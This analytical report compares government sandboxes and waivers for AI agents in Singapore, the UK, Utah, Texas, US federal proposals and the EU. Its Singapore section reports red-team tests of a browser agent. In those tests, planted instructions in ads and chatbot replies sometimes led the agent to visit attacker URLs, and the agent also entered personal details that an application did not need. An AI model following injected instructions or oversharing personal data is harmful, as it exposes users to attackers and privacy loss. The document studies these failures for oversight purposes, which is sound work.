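Singapore's government has also tried agents itself. Teo argued in her *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* that a government unwilling to try agents itself would have little credibility in governing them. In August 2025, IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) began a trial with Google that lasted about four months. Google gave the agencies early access to Project Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser, as Teo announced in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*. The participants published their findings on 20 May 2026.

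They chose three uses with different levels of risk. In the first, the agent checked government websites for faults. According to CSA's *AI Agents* (2026), testers planted inactive pages, filler text and web addresses from unfinished versions of a site, and the agent found them. The agent also measured how quickly pages and searches responded. Planting faults is a fair way to start, but CSA's summary doesn't mention how often the agent raised false alarms, which engineers would have to check.

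The second use was testing other AI systems. The agent typed hostile prompts into chatbots and recorded the replies. Fintech News Singapore reported in *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* that the agent entered prompts with close to full accuracy across languages and formats. But it reads web pages from screenshots and had trouble copying long replies accurately. This can be a problem in a safety test because the harmful part of a reply may be near the end. Early in the trial, the model's own content filters also blocked some of the hostile prompts it was supposed to send.

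The third use, helping people to apply for social assistance, carried the most risk for the public. The agent could guide an applicant through the whole form and detect missing or inconsistent information, such as incomplete financial details. To test whether it would protect privacy, testers gave it personal details that the application didn't need. In what IMDA calls "a significant number of cases", it entered some of them anyway. Testers had logged its reasoning at each step, and found that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on all the information it had.

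#### Human approval

The participants identified several points in the application where a person should step in, such as when the agent lacks the information to complete a field. CSA recommends approving riskier actions in advance. For less risky actions, a later check is enough if someone can reverse the action and the person affected has a way to complain.

By that standard, an applicant should check the form before the agent submits it, because nobody can take back personal data once an agency has received it. The trial also showed that this check has limits. The agent occasionally asked for confirmation before entering unnecessary details, but an applicant who needs the agent because the form is confusing may not know which details are unnecessary either.

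#### Prompt injection

Testers planted malicious instructions in web content, such as advertisements, to see whether the agent would follow them. For the chatbot tests, they considered an attacker who sets up a malicious chatbot and puts instructions in its replies. In some instances, the agent visited whatever web address was in the instructions. During the social assistance trial, it also occasionally went to potentially malicious sites after mistaking ordinary page text for an instruction.

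IMDA suggests a list of permitted websites as one defence. This should work well for social assistance, where the agent needs only a few government sites. It would help less with chatbot testing. The list could stop the agent from following links to other sites, but an attack might come from the chatbot under test, whose replies the agent has to read.

Neither CSA's summary nor IMDA's account gives failure rates, so a reader can't tell whether the agent followed one planted instruction in five or one in five hundred, and can't compare it with a newer agent. The findings are more credible because the trial's organisers, including the agent's maker, had some reason to play down the problems it found.

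### The FCA's two schemes

One of the testers in Singapore's pilot, the London company Advai, tested a tool that uses agents to check suspected scams. Advai is now the FCA's technical partner on AI Live Testing, one of two schemes that the regulator offers to firms with AI products.

The other scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, is for firms that are still exploring and experimenting, as the FCA explained when it launched AI Live Testing. It supplies computing power and synthetic data, which is artificial data made to resemble real records. A firm can test an early version of a payment agent on thousands of invented accounts without risking anyone's money. This is close to the "virtual sandbox" that the FCA wanted industry to build in 2015. But synthetic customers behave as their designers expect, so an agent that works with them may still fail when real customers behave differently.

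AI Live Testing is for products that are nearly ready for the market or already in it. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, presents it as a way out of "POC paralysis", in which firms keep producing proofs of concept but never launch them. Applicants need a mature prototype and a plan to deploy it soon. Participants work with FCA staff and Advai on how to evaluate the product, who is responsible for it, and how to monitor it once customers use it, according to the FCA's call for applications.

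The first group joined in October 2025. The FCA names seven members, including Monzo, NatWest and Santander. Applications for the second group opened on 19 January 2026, and its eight firms began testing in April. They are Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Lloyds Banking Group, whose pensions business, Scottish Widows, was in the first group. Most of the named firms are large, established companies with the resources to test under a regulator's observation, so the results may not apply well to small firms with fewer specialists.

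Agents are only part of the programme. The second group's projects include "agentic payments", in which an agent makes payments for a customer, along with support for investors, explanations of credit scores, identity checks and detection of money laundering. The FCA (2026) lists the firms and projects separately, so outsiders can't tell who is testing the payment agent. The announcement also omits what the agent may buy and the amount at which it has to ask the customer.

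The FCA has no separate rulebook for agents. It has told the prime minister that it will avoid extra regulations for AI and rely on its existing frameworks, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers. AI Live Testing doesn't suspend these rules, unlike the statutory sandboxes that the UK government has proposed. A bank has to work out for itself what a general duty means for an agent that spends a customer's money, so the individual advice is probably the most valuable thing a participant gets.

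Firms outside the tests will have to wait for the published lessons. When the FCA announced the second group, it promised to publish a report on good and poor practice in financial AI later in 2026 and an evaluation of the tests in the first quarter of 2027. In January 2026 it also began a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of what advanced AI will mean for consumers, retail finance and regulators.

### What the public learns

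So far, the public has learned more from Singapore than from the UK. A developer in any country can read how Knovel got past CDL's access controls and try the same method on its own agent, while the FCA has published little more than the names of the firms and the general nature of their projects. But the FCA itself has probably learned more than its Singaporean counterparts, because its staff work with the firms directly and can see how a product performs close to real customers. In Singapore's assurance sandbox, a regulator may see no results.

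Singapore's case studies are less useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular agent is safe, because participants decide how much to reveal. A firm that has fixed a fault can describe it with little risk, as CDL did. A firm with a fault that it couldn't fix would have a strong incentive to describe only its methods, and readers couldn't distinguish it from a firm whose product had passed.

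The Google trial is more open about failures, and it covers an agent that acts on real websites. But the agencies describe most of the findings in words where numbers would have been more useful. The organisers of all these schemes could publish the total number of agents tested, attacks tried and attacks that succeeded across all participants, without revealing any participant's secrets. The FCA could still do so in its 2027 evaluation.

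## What happens when a sandbox suspends existing rules?

Some governments go further than Singapore and the FCA's current schemes and suspend a rule for the length of a trial. The waiver is usually a contract with one firm, which identifies the rule blocking it and proposes safeguards to replace that rule. The waiver protects the firm only while the firm follows those safeguards. Competitors still have to follow the rule, and customers can normally still sue if the product harms them.

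### Utah's prescription agent

Utah publishes its waiver agreements, which show what the state gave up and what it got in return. One is with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for 192 common drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, calls the system an autonomous AI agent. The system checks the patient's identity, reads the drug and dose from a photograph of the label, and looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a prescription network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, decides whether to renew, and sends the order to a pharmacy. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

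The obstacle was licensing. Utah lets only licensed professionals authorise prescriptions, and software can't hold a licence.

Any business that uses AI and has or intends to have customers in Utah can apply for regulatory relief if it would benefit from an exemption. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a health-care applicant first submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages, then a full one of 20 to 50 pages or more. Outside clinicians and technical experts review the full proposal. The office also tries the product, and prefers an isolated test environment where its staff can attack the product. The head of the agency responsible for the rule must also sign any waiver, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

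#### What the state lifted

Doctronic, the AI office and Utah's Division of Professional Licensing signed their 12-month agreement in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is signed, despite its title. In it, the division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals. The agreement also relaxes some telehealth requirements, including a duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

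The agreement also protects doctors. Each renewal goes out under a licensed physician's name, and the division promises not to discipline that physician for unlawful or unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient. The office now assures the public that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". The standards themselves haven't changed, but under the 2025 agreement the division wouldn't enforce some of them against the named prescriber.

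#### What Doctronic had to do in return

Doctronic agreed to reduce human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly and physicians review every one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases. In every phase, pharmacists can refer a renewal to a Doctronic physician, and patients can ask for a human at any time.

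The office has since tightened the first step by requiring Doctronic to complete 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance. A good record on blood pressure tablets therefore no longer counts toward automating antidepressants. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

Each month Doctronic must report how many requests its system accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and what users complained about, and must include a random sample of anonymised cases. It must also report any harmful outcome it learns of. Within 30 days after its time in the sandbox ends, it must give the state a final report on harm, complaints and lawsuits.

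All other laws still apply, including those on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure. Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state that arise from its work. The office's current terms also require companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to insure themselves. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, which also ends the protection. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026. The office can extend a pilot twice, by 12 months each time, but must make a new decision to do so.

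#### The medical board's objection

Doctronic had promised to share its results with the state medical board. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of its 14 members signed. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), and the pilot continued. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme.

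The board had a point, because a waiver replaces a general rule with custom safeguards, and the people who enforced the old rule are well placed to notice what those safeguards miss. The office has since formed a working group with the board and shows it new clinical proposals. The office will need the help. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, includes a request for members to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

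Some newer pilots go beyond prescription renewals. Nolla Health's system can issue first prescriptions for mild acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. The system then prescribes by itself for 500 patients, and those prescriptions are reviewed daily after they are issued. After that, a sample is checked weekly. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the product is a medical device that needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If it is, Utah's approval does not remove that requirement.

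### Texas and Delaware

Texas has a broader programme under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources can approve tests of up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause. An applicant describes its system, assesses the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explains how it would limit harm. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency can pursue the company for breaking a waived rule. The state can't waive the act's own bans, including the one on building AI to encourage self-harm or crime. Participants report every quarter on performance, risks and feedback from the people affected.

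In 2025 Delaware adopted House Joint Resolution 7, which asks its AI commission to work with the secretary of state on a sandbox for "agentic" AI. The resolution asks for a design and doesn't waive any rules. But the law firm Hooper Lundy lists Delaware with Arizona and Texas among the states with active sandbox programmes, so a company may want to check which ones it can apply to.

The design of Delaware's sandbox could matter well outside the state, because most large American companies are incorporated there and Delaware law governs their internal affairs wherever they operate. If the sandbox covered company law, a waiver could let a firm use an agent for corporate decisions or filings in all its offices, whereas Doctronic's waiver is useful only for patients in Utah.

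### The SANDBOX Act

The *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would also allow U.S. federal rules to be waived. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the bill on 10 September 2025. It would put the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in charge. A company would send the director a list of the rules it wanted waived, along with the expected benefits, the foreseeable risks and its plans for reducing those risks.

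The director would have 14 days to pass the application to the agency responsible for each rule, such as the FDA. The agency would then have 90 days to decide, and could ask for 30 more. If it didn't answer, the director would presume that it had no objection and could proceed. This would constrain a small agency with many technical applications, because it would lose its chance to object if it missed the deadline.

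A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was breaking its agreement. Waivers could cover agencies' rules and guidance, including rules that a statute requires an agency to write, but not the statutes themselves.

The bill isn't law. In May 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2750* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to Cruz's committee on the day he introduced it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Cruz would have to introduce it again.

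#### The supporters' case

Cruz presents the bill as a way for companies to test and launch AI without "outdated or inflexible federal rules", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The committee also cites safeguards against risks to health, public safety and consumers. In *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements, the committee adds that the wider framework would help America win the AI race against China.

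The bill would not give AI companies general immunity. A company would have to warn consumers that they were using a product under test and report harm within 72 hours. Consumers could still sue for actual damages or ask a court to stop the harm. Agencies would have to weigh the benefits against the risks and give reasons for refusing.

But several of the safeguards are narrow. The bill defines a risk of economic damage as one likely to cause "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". That would cover an agent that crashed a delivery robot into a fence, but it might not cover one that sent someone's savings to a fraudster, which is one of the most obvious ways for an agent to do damage. The bill's other two categories of risk are health and safety, and unfair or deceptive practices, so leaked personal data has no separate category.

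#### The critics' case

The bill's critics include the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Critics' concern about the concentration of power in the White House has the clearest support in the bill's text. If an agency refused a waiver, the company could appeal to the director, who could approve it without the agency's consent after deciding that the company had answered the agency's concerns. In Utah, by contrast, the regulator has to co-sign.

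The director could also apply for waivers without waiting for a company to ask. If an agency refused, the director would write a reply to its objections and then judge whether that reply was good enough. Other companies could apply to use any resulting waiver, which would make the programme look much more like a way to suspend a rule for an industry than a trial of one product. Courts could review some of the decisions, but that would be slow.

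Ending a waiver early would also be hard. The federal director could revoke one only if the company broke its agreement and failed to fix the problem when given at least 30 days. If a company kept its agreement but its agent turned out to be dangerous, Utah could end the pilot the same day, but the federal director could not use the revocation clause and might have to wait for the renewal date.

### The UK's AI Growth Lab

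The UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025 and asked for views on it until early January 2026. Firms would test AI products under temporarily modified rules, and a licence would set the conditions. The authorities could stop a test if the risks became unacceptable, and could fine a firm that broke the licence terms. The government considered running the lab centrally or leaving it to individual regulators.

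The UK proposal ruled out changes to consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. This list is much longer than Utah's or the SANDBOX Act's, but it is difficult to apply. Utah's rule that only licensed people may prescribe is a safety provision on any ordinary reading, and so are most of the rules that keep an agent from treating patients. If the UK read its list broadly, the lab could waive little beyond paperwork, but a narrow reading would require officials to decide case by case which safety rules really protect anyone.

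In May 2026 the government announced the Regulating for Growth Bill, which is meant to give sandboxes of this kind a legal basis. The announcement didn't suspend any rules. Regulators need an Act of Parliament before they can set aside requirements that other legislation imposes on them. Similarly, the FCA couldn't waive EU requirements in 2015.

### Whether a waiver shows that a rule is unnecessary

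Governments often defend waivers as experiments. Utah's office says gathering evidence is the main reason for its agreements, because a pilot can show whether the state should update a rule. But a pilot can show this only if someone measures harm against a baseline. If two in every 1,000 patients have a bad reaction after an AI renews their prescription, the state can't tell whether the licensing rule was protecting anyone until it knows the rate for renewals by doctors.

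Utah comes closest to requiring such a comparison. It currently expects companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, alongside a measured rate of disagreement among the reviewers. The published terms of the Texas programme and the SANDBOX Act call for performance data or incident reports, but neither requires a baseline.

In Doctronic's first five months, its system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. One or the other approved 97% of the recommended renewals, so the second physician approved about two thirds of those the first had not. The state told the medical board that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other.

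That is encouraging, but a second opinion on disputed cases alone is a poor baseline. Two doctors are most likely to differ on these cases, which are the hardest, so human agreement looks lower than it is. A better baseline would have two physicians independently judge the same random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation. The state has begun an independent review.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a recent fainting spell, the reviewer might not know about it either, and the two would agree on the wrong answer. Access to the patient's medical records would help. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require this access, and compared the information available in the pilot with what clinicians have in ordinary renewals. This is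 the right comparison, though it covers the information used to make a decision and not what happens to the patient.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that there had been no serious safety incidents and that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. An outside team had attacked the system and found potential weaknesses, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users. A clinician still had to authorise every request at that stage, so the results reflect the AI and a clinician working together. They can't show what would happen without the clinician, which the waiver is meant to test.

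The number of patients is also small. If unsupervised renewals seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a trial of 250 patients would have about a 78% chance of producing no cases of serious harm (0.999^250). With 1,250 patients, that chance would still be 29%.

Weak evidence would have larger consequences under the SANDBOX Act. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them, and Congress could vote on the list under a fast-track procedure. Companies would report the benefits of their waivers, with studies, surveys or other figures where they had them, and would report harm by describing incidents. A rule that prevents rare accidents could easily look unnecessary if none happened in two years without it.

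A fair test would count the same outcomes, such as side effects, hospital visits and missed doses, among similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions in the same months. Utah could add this comparison to Doctronic's terms if it extends the pilot, and the UK could make an equivalent one a condition of its licences.

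## What do EU sandboxes offer, and can agents already in use enter them?

EU sandboxes offer supervision, legal advice and protection from some fines, but they don't suspend rules the way Utah does. An agent already in use generally can't enter one unchanged, because the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, reserves the sandboxes for systems that aren't yet on the market or in service. The European Commission has drafted rules that would also admit an agent already in use if its provider plans to modify it substantially.

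Member states are still building their sandboxes. Each originally had until 2 August 2026 to open one. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It took effect on 27 July.

The Omnibus also postponed the rules that give firms most reason to want a sandbox. The Act's heaviest requirements, such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, apply to "high-risk" systems, which would include a recruitment agent like Singapore's Savos. These requirements will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

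### From application to exit report

Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one national sandbox. A government can run one alone or with other countries, or join an existing one that gives its firms equivalent coverage, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

Only providers can lead an application. A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. A deployer, which uses the system professionally, can join a provider's application. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, authorities must tell applicants their decision within three months, and small firms pay nothing apart from exceptional costs.

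The provider and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) would require the plan to state the project's aims and end date, the legal requirements it will examine, and the safeguards against risk. The two sides could revise the plan during the project, which suits agents because a developer may want to switch to a newer model halfway through. But the required contents don't include the model version, tools or permissions, so an authority would have to ask for these details to know exactly which agent it was supervising.

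Supervision consists mainly of guidance. Officials help the provider identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and consider whether its safeguards work. They also explain what the law requires. If the agent handles personal data, the data protection authority must take part. Article 57 doesn't require simulated attacks or any other technical test, so whether an agent undergoes them depends on its sandbox plan.

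When the project ends, the authority writes an exit report on the project's activities and lessons. Under the draft, the authority would have two months to deliver the report, which would cover the legal questions examined, how the participants resolved them, and any serious incidents. The provider can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed.

A provider can use both documents in its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing, before sale, that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, an outside organisation called a notified body does the assessment. Notified bodies and the authorities that check products on the market must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". But neither document is a certificate, and under the draft, leaving a sandbox creates no presumption that the system complies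 and doesn't amount to approval to sell it.

The faster assessment will make little difference to many agents. Among the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems currently involve a notified body. The provider of a recruitment agent assesses its own product, so an exit report would help the provider mainly if an authority later questioned that assessment.

The public may never see the report, because the authority can publish it only if the provider agrees. Even the Commission needs the provider's agreement to read it. Authorities must publish annual reports, or extracts from them, covering incidents and lessons learned. The draft would also let them publish key findings that aren't confidential. A company choosing between two agents may therefore find general lessons about agents but not how either one performed.

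### Fines, damage and the power to stop a trial

If a participant keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities can't fine it for breaching the AI Act. This protection adds little for a firm that tests an agent in an isolated environment, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a system reaches the market or enters service.

The protection also extends to other laws if the authority responsible for them took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance. This matters more for agents because data protection law applies as soon as a developer feeds real emails or customer records into a prototype, and a mistake could otherwise lead to a large fine. A firm gets no protection under a law whose regulator did not take part, so the provider of an agent that gives financial advice, for example, would want the financial regulator involved from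 the start.

Participants remain liable under ordinary law for damage to others, as they do in Singapore's and the FCA's schemes.

The authority can suspend a trial, temporarily or permanently, if it finds a significant risk that the provider can't effectively reduce. Under the draft, it could also suspend a trial if a participant breaks the plan's terms.

### Reusing personal data

Article 59 lets a sandbox participant reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. This is the closest the EU scheme comes to relaxing a rule. The project must serve a substantial public interest in a field such as health, energy, transport or public services. The participant must also need the data to meet the high-risk requirements and be unable to meet them with anonymous or synthetic data.

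Article 59's hardest condition for an agent is that the processing may not lead to decisions or measures that affect the people in the data. The law firm WilmerHale calls this condition particularly challenging in *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024). A hospital could replay last year's patient messages to a booking agent in an isolated test environment and see which appointments the agent would have moved, but it couldn't rely on Article 59 to let the agent move a real patient's appointment.

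### Real-world testing inside and outside a sandbox

Article 60 also lets providers test high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. The two routes differ in what the provider receives and how much time it has.

| | Inside a sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Innovative AI systems that the authority admits | High-risk systems only |
| Approval | The authority agrees to the test as part of the sandbox plan | The authority approves a separate plan, and 30 days' silence usually counts as approval |
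| Duration | As agreed in the plan, with possible extensions | Six months, plus up to six more |
| Consent | Required for tests of high-risk systems | Required |
| Protection from fines | Yes, if the provider follows the plan and guidance | No equivalent |
| Exit report | Yes | No |

Testing an agent outside a sandbox is quicker, but the provider gets less support. The provider submits its plan to the national market surveillance authority, registers the test in an EU database, and can begin if it hears nothing for 30 days, unless national law requires an explicit answer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. An understaffed authority could therefore approve a test without anyone having read the plan.

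The Omnibus opened this route to AI in more products, including medical devices. It also allows member states to create their own testing frameworks for AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery. Ordinary coding or shopping agents can't use the route because they aren't high-risk. Their developers rarely need it, since they can start by releasing an agent to a small group of customers under ordinary law, without a conformity assessment.

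People who take part in real-world tests must first give informed consent. Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024) lists what the provider has to explain, including the aims of the test, its expected duration and any inconvenience. Law enforcement tests are exempt if asking for consent would prevent the test.

This works for a recruitment agent that interviews applicants, since each applicant can agree or refuse before the interview. It's harder to apply to an agent that manages someone's inbox. The user can consent, but the agent will also read and answer messages from people who have never heard of the test. The Act defines a subject as someone who "participates" in the testing, and it is unclear whether these people do.

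Article 60 also requires the provider to be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A recruiter can ignore a CV score, but an agent's developer can't reliably recall an email or a bank transfer, so it would probably have to hold such actions for human approval. The trial would then reveal less about how the agent behaves without that check.

### Which agents can enter

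Article 57 describes testing for a limited time "before" a system is placed on the market or put into service, and Article 60 has the same limit. An agent that is already in use and isn't going to change fits neither route. The exception for agents that will change comes from Article 3 of the European Commission's draft, and the final text might differ.

#### An agent already on sale

Suppose a company sells an accounting agent and wants an authority to observe how the agent behaves with existing customers. The company can't enter a sandbox with the version it already sells. It can ask for non-binding guidance through a website that the Commission must set up for sandboxes, but nobody will supervise a trial or write an exit report.

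Some of these agents will also be exempt from the high-risk requirements for a time. If a high-risk system is put on the market before the requirements start to apply, it will have to meet them only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A recruitment agent released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside both the requirements and the sandbox as long as its design did not change significantly, although the Act's bans would still apply.

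#### An agent that an update will change

Under the draft, an update can make an agent eligible again if it amounts to a "substantial modification". The AI Act defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee in its first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

The definition of a substantial modification is hard to apply to agents. Most agents aren't high-risk and will never have a conformity assessment, and even high-risk ones don't need one yet. Authorities will have to decide which changes count as unforeseen without an assessment to compare them with. Once assessments exist, a provider that included regular model updates in its first one could be at a disadvantage, because a new model might not qualify as a substantial modification even if the agent behaved quite differently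 afterwards.

New tools and permissions raise the same question. Giving an accounting agent the power to make payments changes its risks far more than rewording a prompt does, and arguably changes its purpose too, so the provider would have a good case for admission. The case would be less clear if the provider only connected the agent to a second customer database.

The draft admits a system that "will be" substantially modified, so the provider should also apply before releasing the update and keep the new version from customers until the trial. The authority may take three months to decide. A developer that moved as fast as Singapore's GovTech did with its coding agents could have replaced the new version before the trial ended.

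Article 57 makes "providers and prospective providers" liable for damage, but protects only "prospective providers" from fines. This may be loose drafting, but a company that already sells an earlier version of its agent should ask the authority to confirm in writing that it is protected from fines.

#### An agent that a company builds for itself

Many companies buy access to a general-purpose model, add instructions and tools, and use the resulting agent internally. Under the Act, an insurer that builds a claims agent this way is the agent's provider, even if it thinks of itself as a deployer because another company made the model. This is because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". The insurer can therefore apply to a sandbox before it starts using the agent.

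An informal pilot could prevent the insurer from entering the sandbox. If ten employees start to handle real claims with the agent, the insurer has arguably put it into service. Real-world testing is exempt from counting as putting a system into service only if it meets the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. The insurer would do better to apply first, or to keep its early tests in an isolated environment with invented claims.

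A company that buys a finished agent and only adjusts its settings usually remains a deployer, so it needs the provider as a partner in its sandbox application. It can become the provider if it turns a general office agent into a high-risk one, for example by making it rank job applicants. It would then need to know a lot about a product it didn't design. In July, the European Union amended the Act to spell out what the original provider must give it, including technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers mustn't turn its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably do so.

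### The AI Office's sandbox

The Omnibus also allows but does not require the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to set up an EU-level sandbox. According to the law firm CMS, the original proposal was for the sandbox to operate from 2028. The final text contains no date.

This sandbox would cover agents whose model and surrounding system come from the same company or group, such as Google's Project Mariner, the browser agent that Singapore tested. It would also cover AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities would remain responsible for several groups of systems that have their own supervisors, including AI in medical devices, critical infrastructure and the courts.

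Small and medium-sized firms get priority, but few of them fit this scope, because few both train a general-purpose model and build an agent on it. A start-up that builds on another company's model belongs in a national sandbox, as does the insurer with its claims agent. The priority rule may therefore help few of the firms it is meant for, unless more of them start to develop their own models.

### What exists so far

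The Commission had not adopted its implementing regulation by April 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The Commission had invited comments on the draft until 13 January (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, commented formally in March (EDPS, 2026).

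The July amendments left the draft incomplete by requiring the Commission to add rules on governance, including the role of data protection authorities and coordination between the national and EU levels. The draft applies only to sandboxes run by member states or by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which may open one for EU institutions. It doesn't cover the AI Office's sandbox, which had no legal basis when it was drafted. A firm hoping to enter with a modified agent should check the Official Journal for a final version before relying on the exception.

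Some countries started sandboxes before the AI Act required them. Spain launched a pilot in 2022, two years before the Act became law, and a royal decree opened it to high-risk systems. A recruitment agent could in principle qualify, though the pilot wasn't designed specifically for agents. Officials can learn from the pilot how to run an application round and advise on the high-risk requirements, but it began before most of today's agents existed.

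Germany has prepared by running a simulation, which lets officials rehearse the steps from application to exit report and find gaps in the procedure before a company depends on it. A simulation can't show whether the authority has enough engineers to supervise ten real projects at once. According to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sandbox lessons are to be available to everyone who develops AI. Participants can keep their exit reports private, so how much is shared will depend on them.

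France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has advised developers for several years, including those of France Travail's tool for jobseekers. It doesn't call its programme a "regulatory sandbox" because EU data protection law doesn't allow it to lift legal constraints. An advisory programme like this doesn't automatically satisfy Article 57 of the AI Act, which requires a sandbox with its own plan and exit report. The AI Office has to publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes and keep it current, which should make it easier to see which countries are ready.

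### Uneven support and late rules

Products at different stages need different help, which makes sandboxes harder to design. The European Parliamentary Research Service points to a possible gap in support between early projects and those in late development. In its draft, the Commission accepts that applicants will differ in maturity and tells authorities to work with existing EU test facilities and innovation hubs, which can help with earlier work. But it also makes "maturity and economic viability" a selection criterion, so a start-up with a rough prototype could lose its place to a company that needs the advice less.

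A more serious concern is that sandboxes may differ too much between countries. Each country funds its own authority, so some will have more staff and expertise than others, and the research service warns that providers might choose the less demanding sandboxes. The Commission's answer is common eligibility rules, selection criteria and report contents, with shared templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate. Countries can also pool their resources in a joint sandbox.

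Mutual recognition could make the problem worse. Article 58 requires that participation in one country's sandbox have the same legal effects across the EU. This spares a firm from repeating the process in 27 countries, but it also makes a lenient authority's report count for as much as a strict one's. Common templates give both reports the same headings, even if one agent was tested less thoroughly than the other. The Commission could reduce the incentive by requiring each report to state which tests the authority ran and which it left to the provider.

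On 4 December 2026 member states also agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles allow for temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, but they are only a recommendation, so they don't give AI authorities the power to waive the AI Act. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) argues that the Commission's September proposal for these principles goes beyond administrative coordination, and calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

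*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) argues that the AI Act can be seen as a space for perpetual experimentation, which makes it a less stable form of regulation. The sandboxes themselves seem to add little instability, since participants must still meet every requirement before they sell a high-risk system. Firms have had more trouble with changing deadlines and missing guidance.

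The research service complained about the timing because countries had to design sandboxes and train staff without the Commission's detailed rules. The Commission's draft encourages countries to run pilots even before they formally appoint the responsible authorities, and the Omnibus has given them another year. It also allows the Commission to provide technical support and tools.

The new dates still leave very little time to use a sandbox before the high-risk requirements apply. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, a recruitment firm that applies that day may wait until early November for a decision. The requirements start to apply to its agent on 2 December. Even a three-month trial would run until February 2028, and the exit report might not arrive until April. A competitor that skipped the sandbox and released its agent in November 2027 wouldn't have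 to meet the requirements until it significantly changed the design. Until December 2027, the firms with the most to learn from a sandbox therefore have a good commercial reason not to wait for one.

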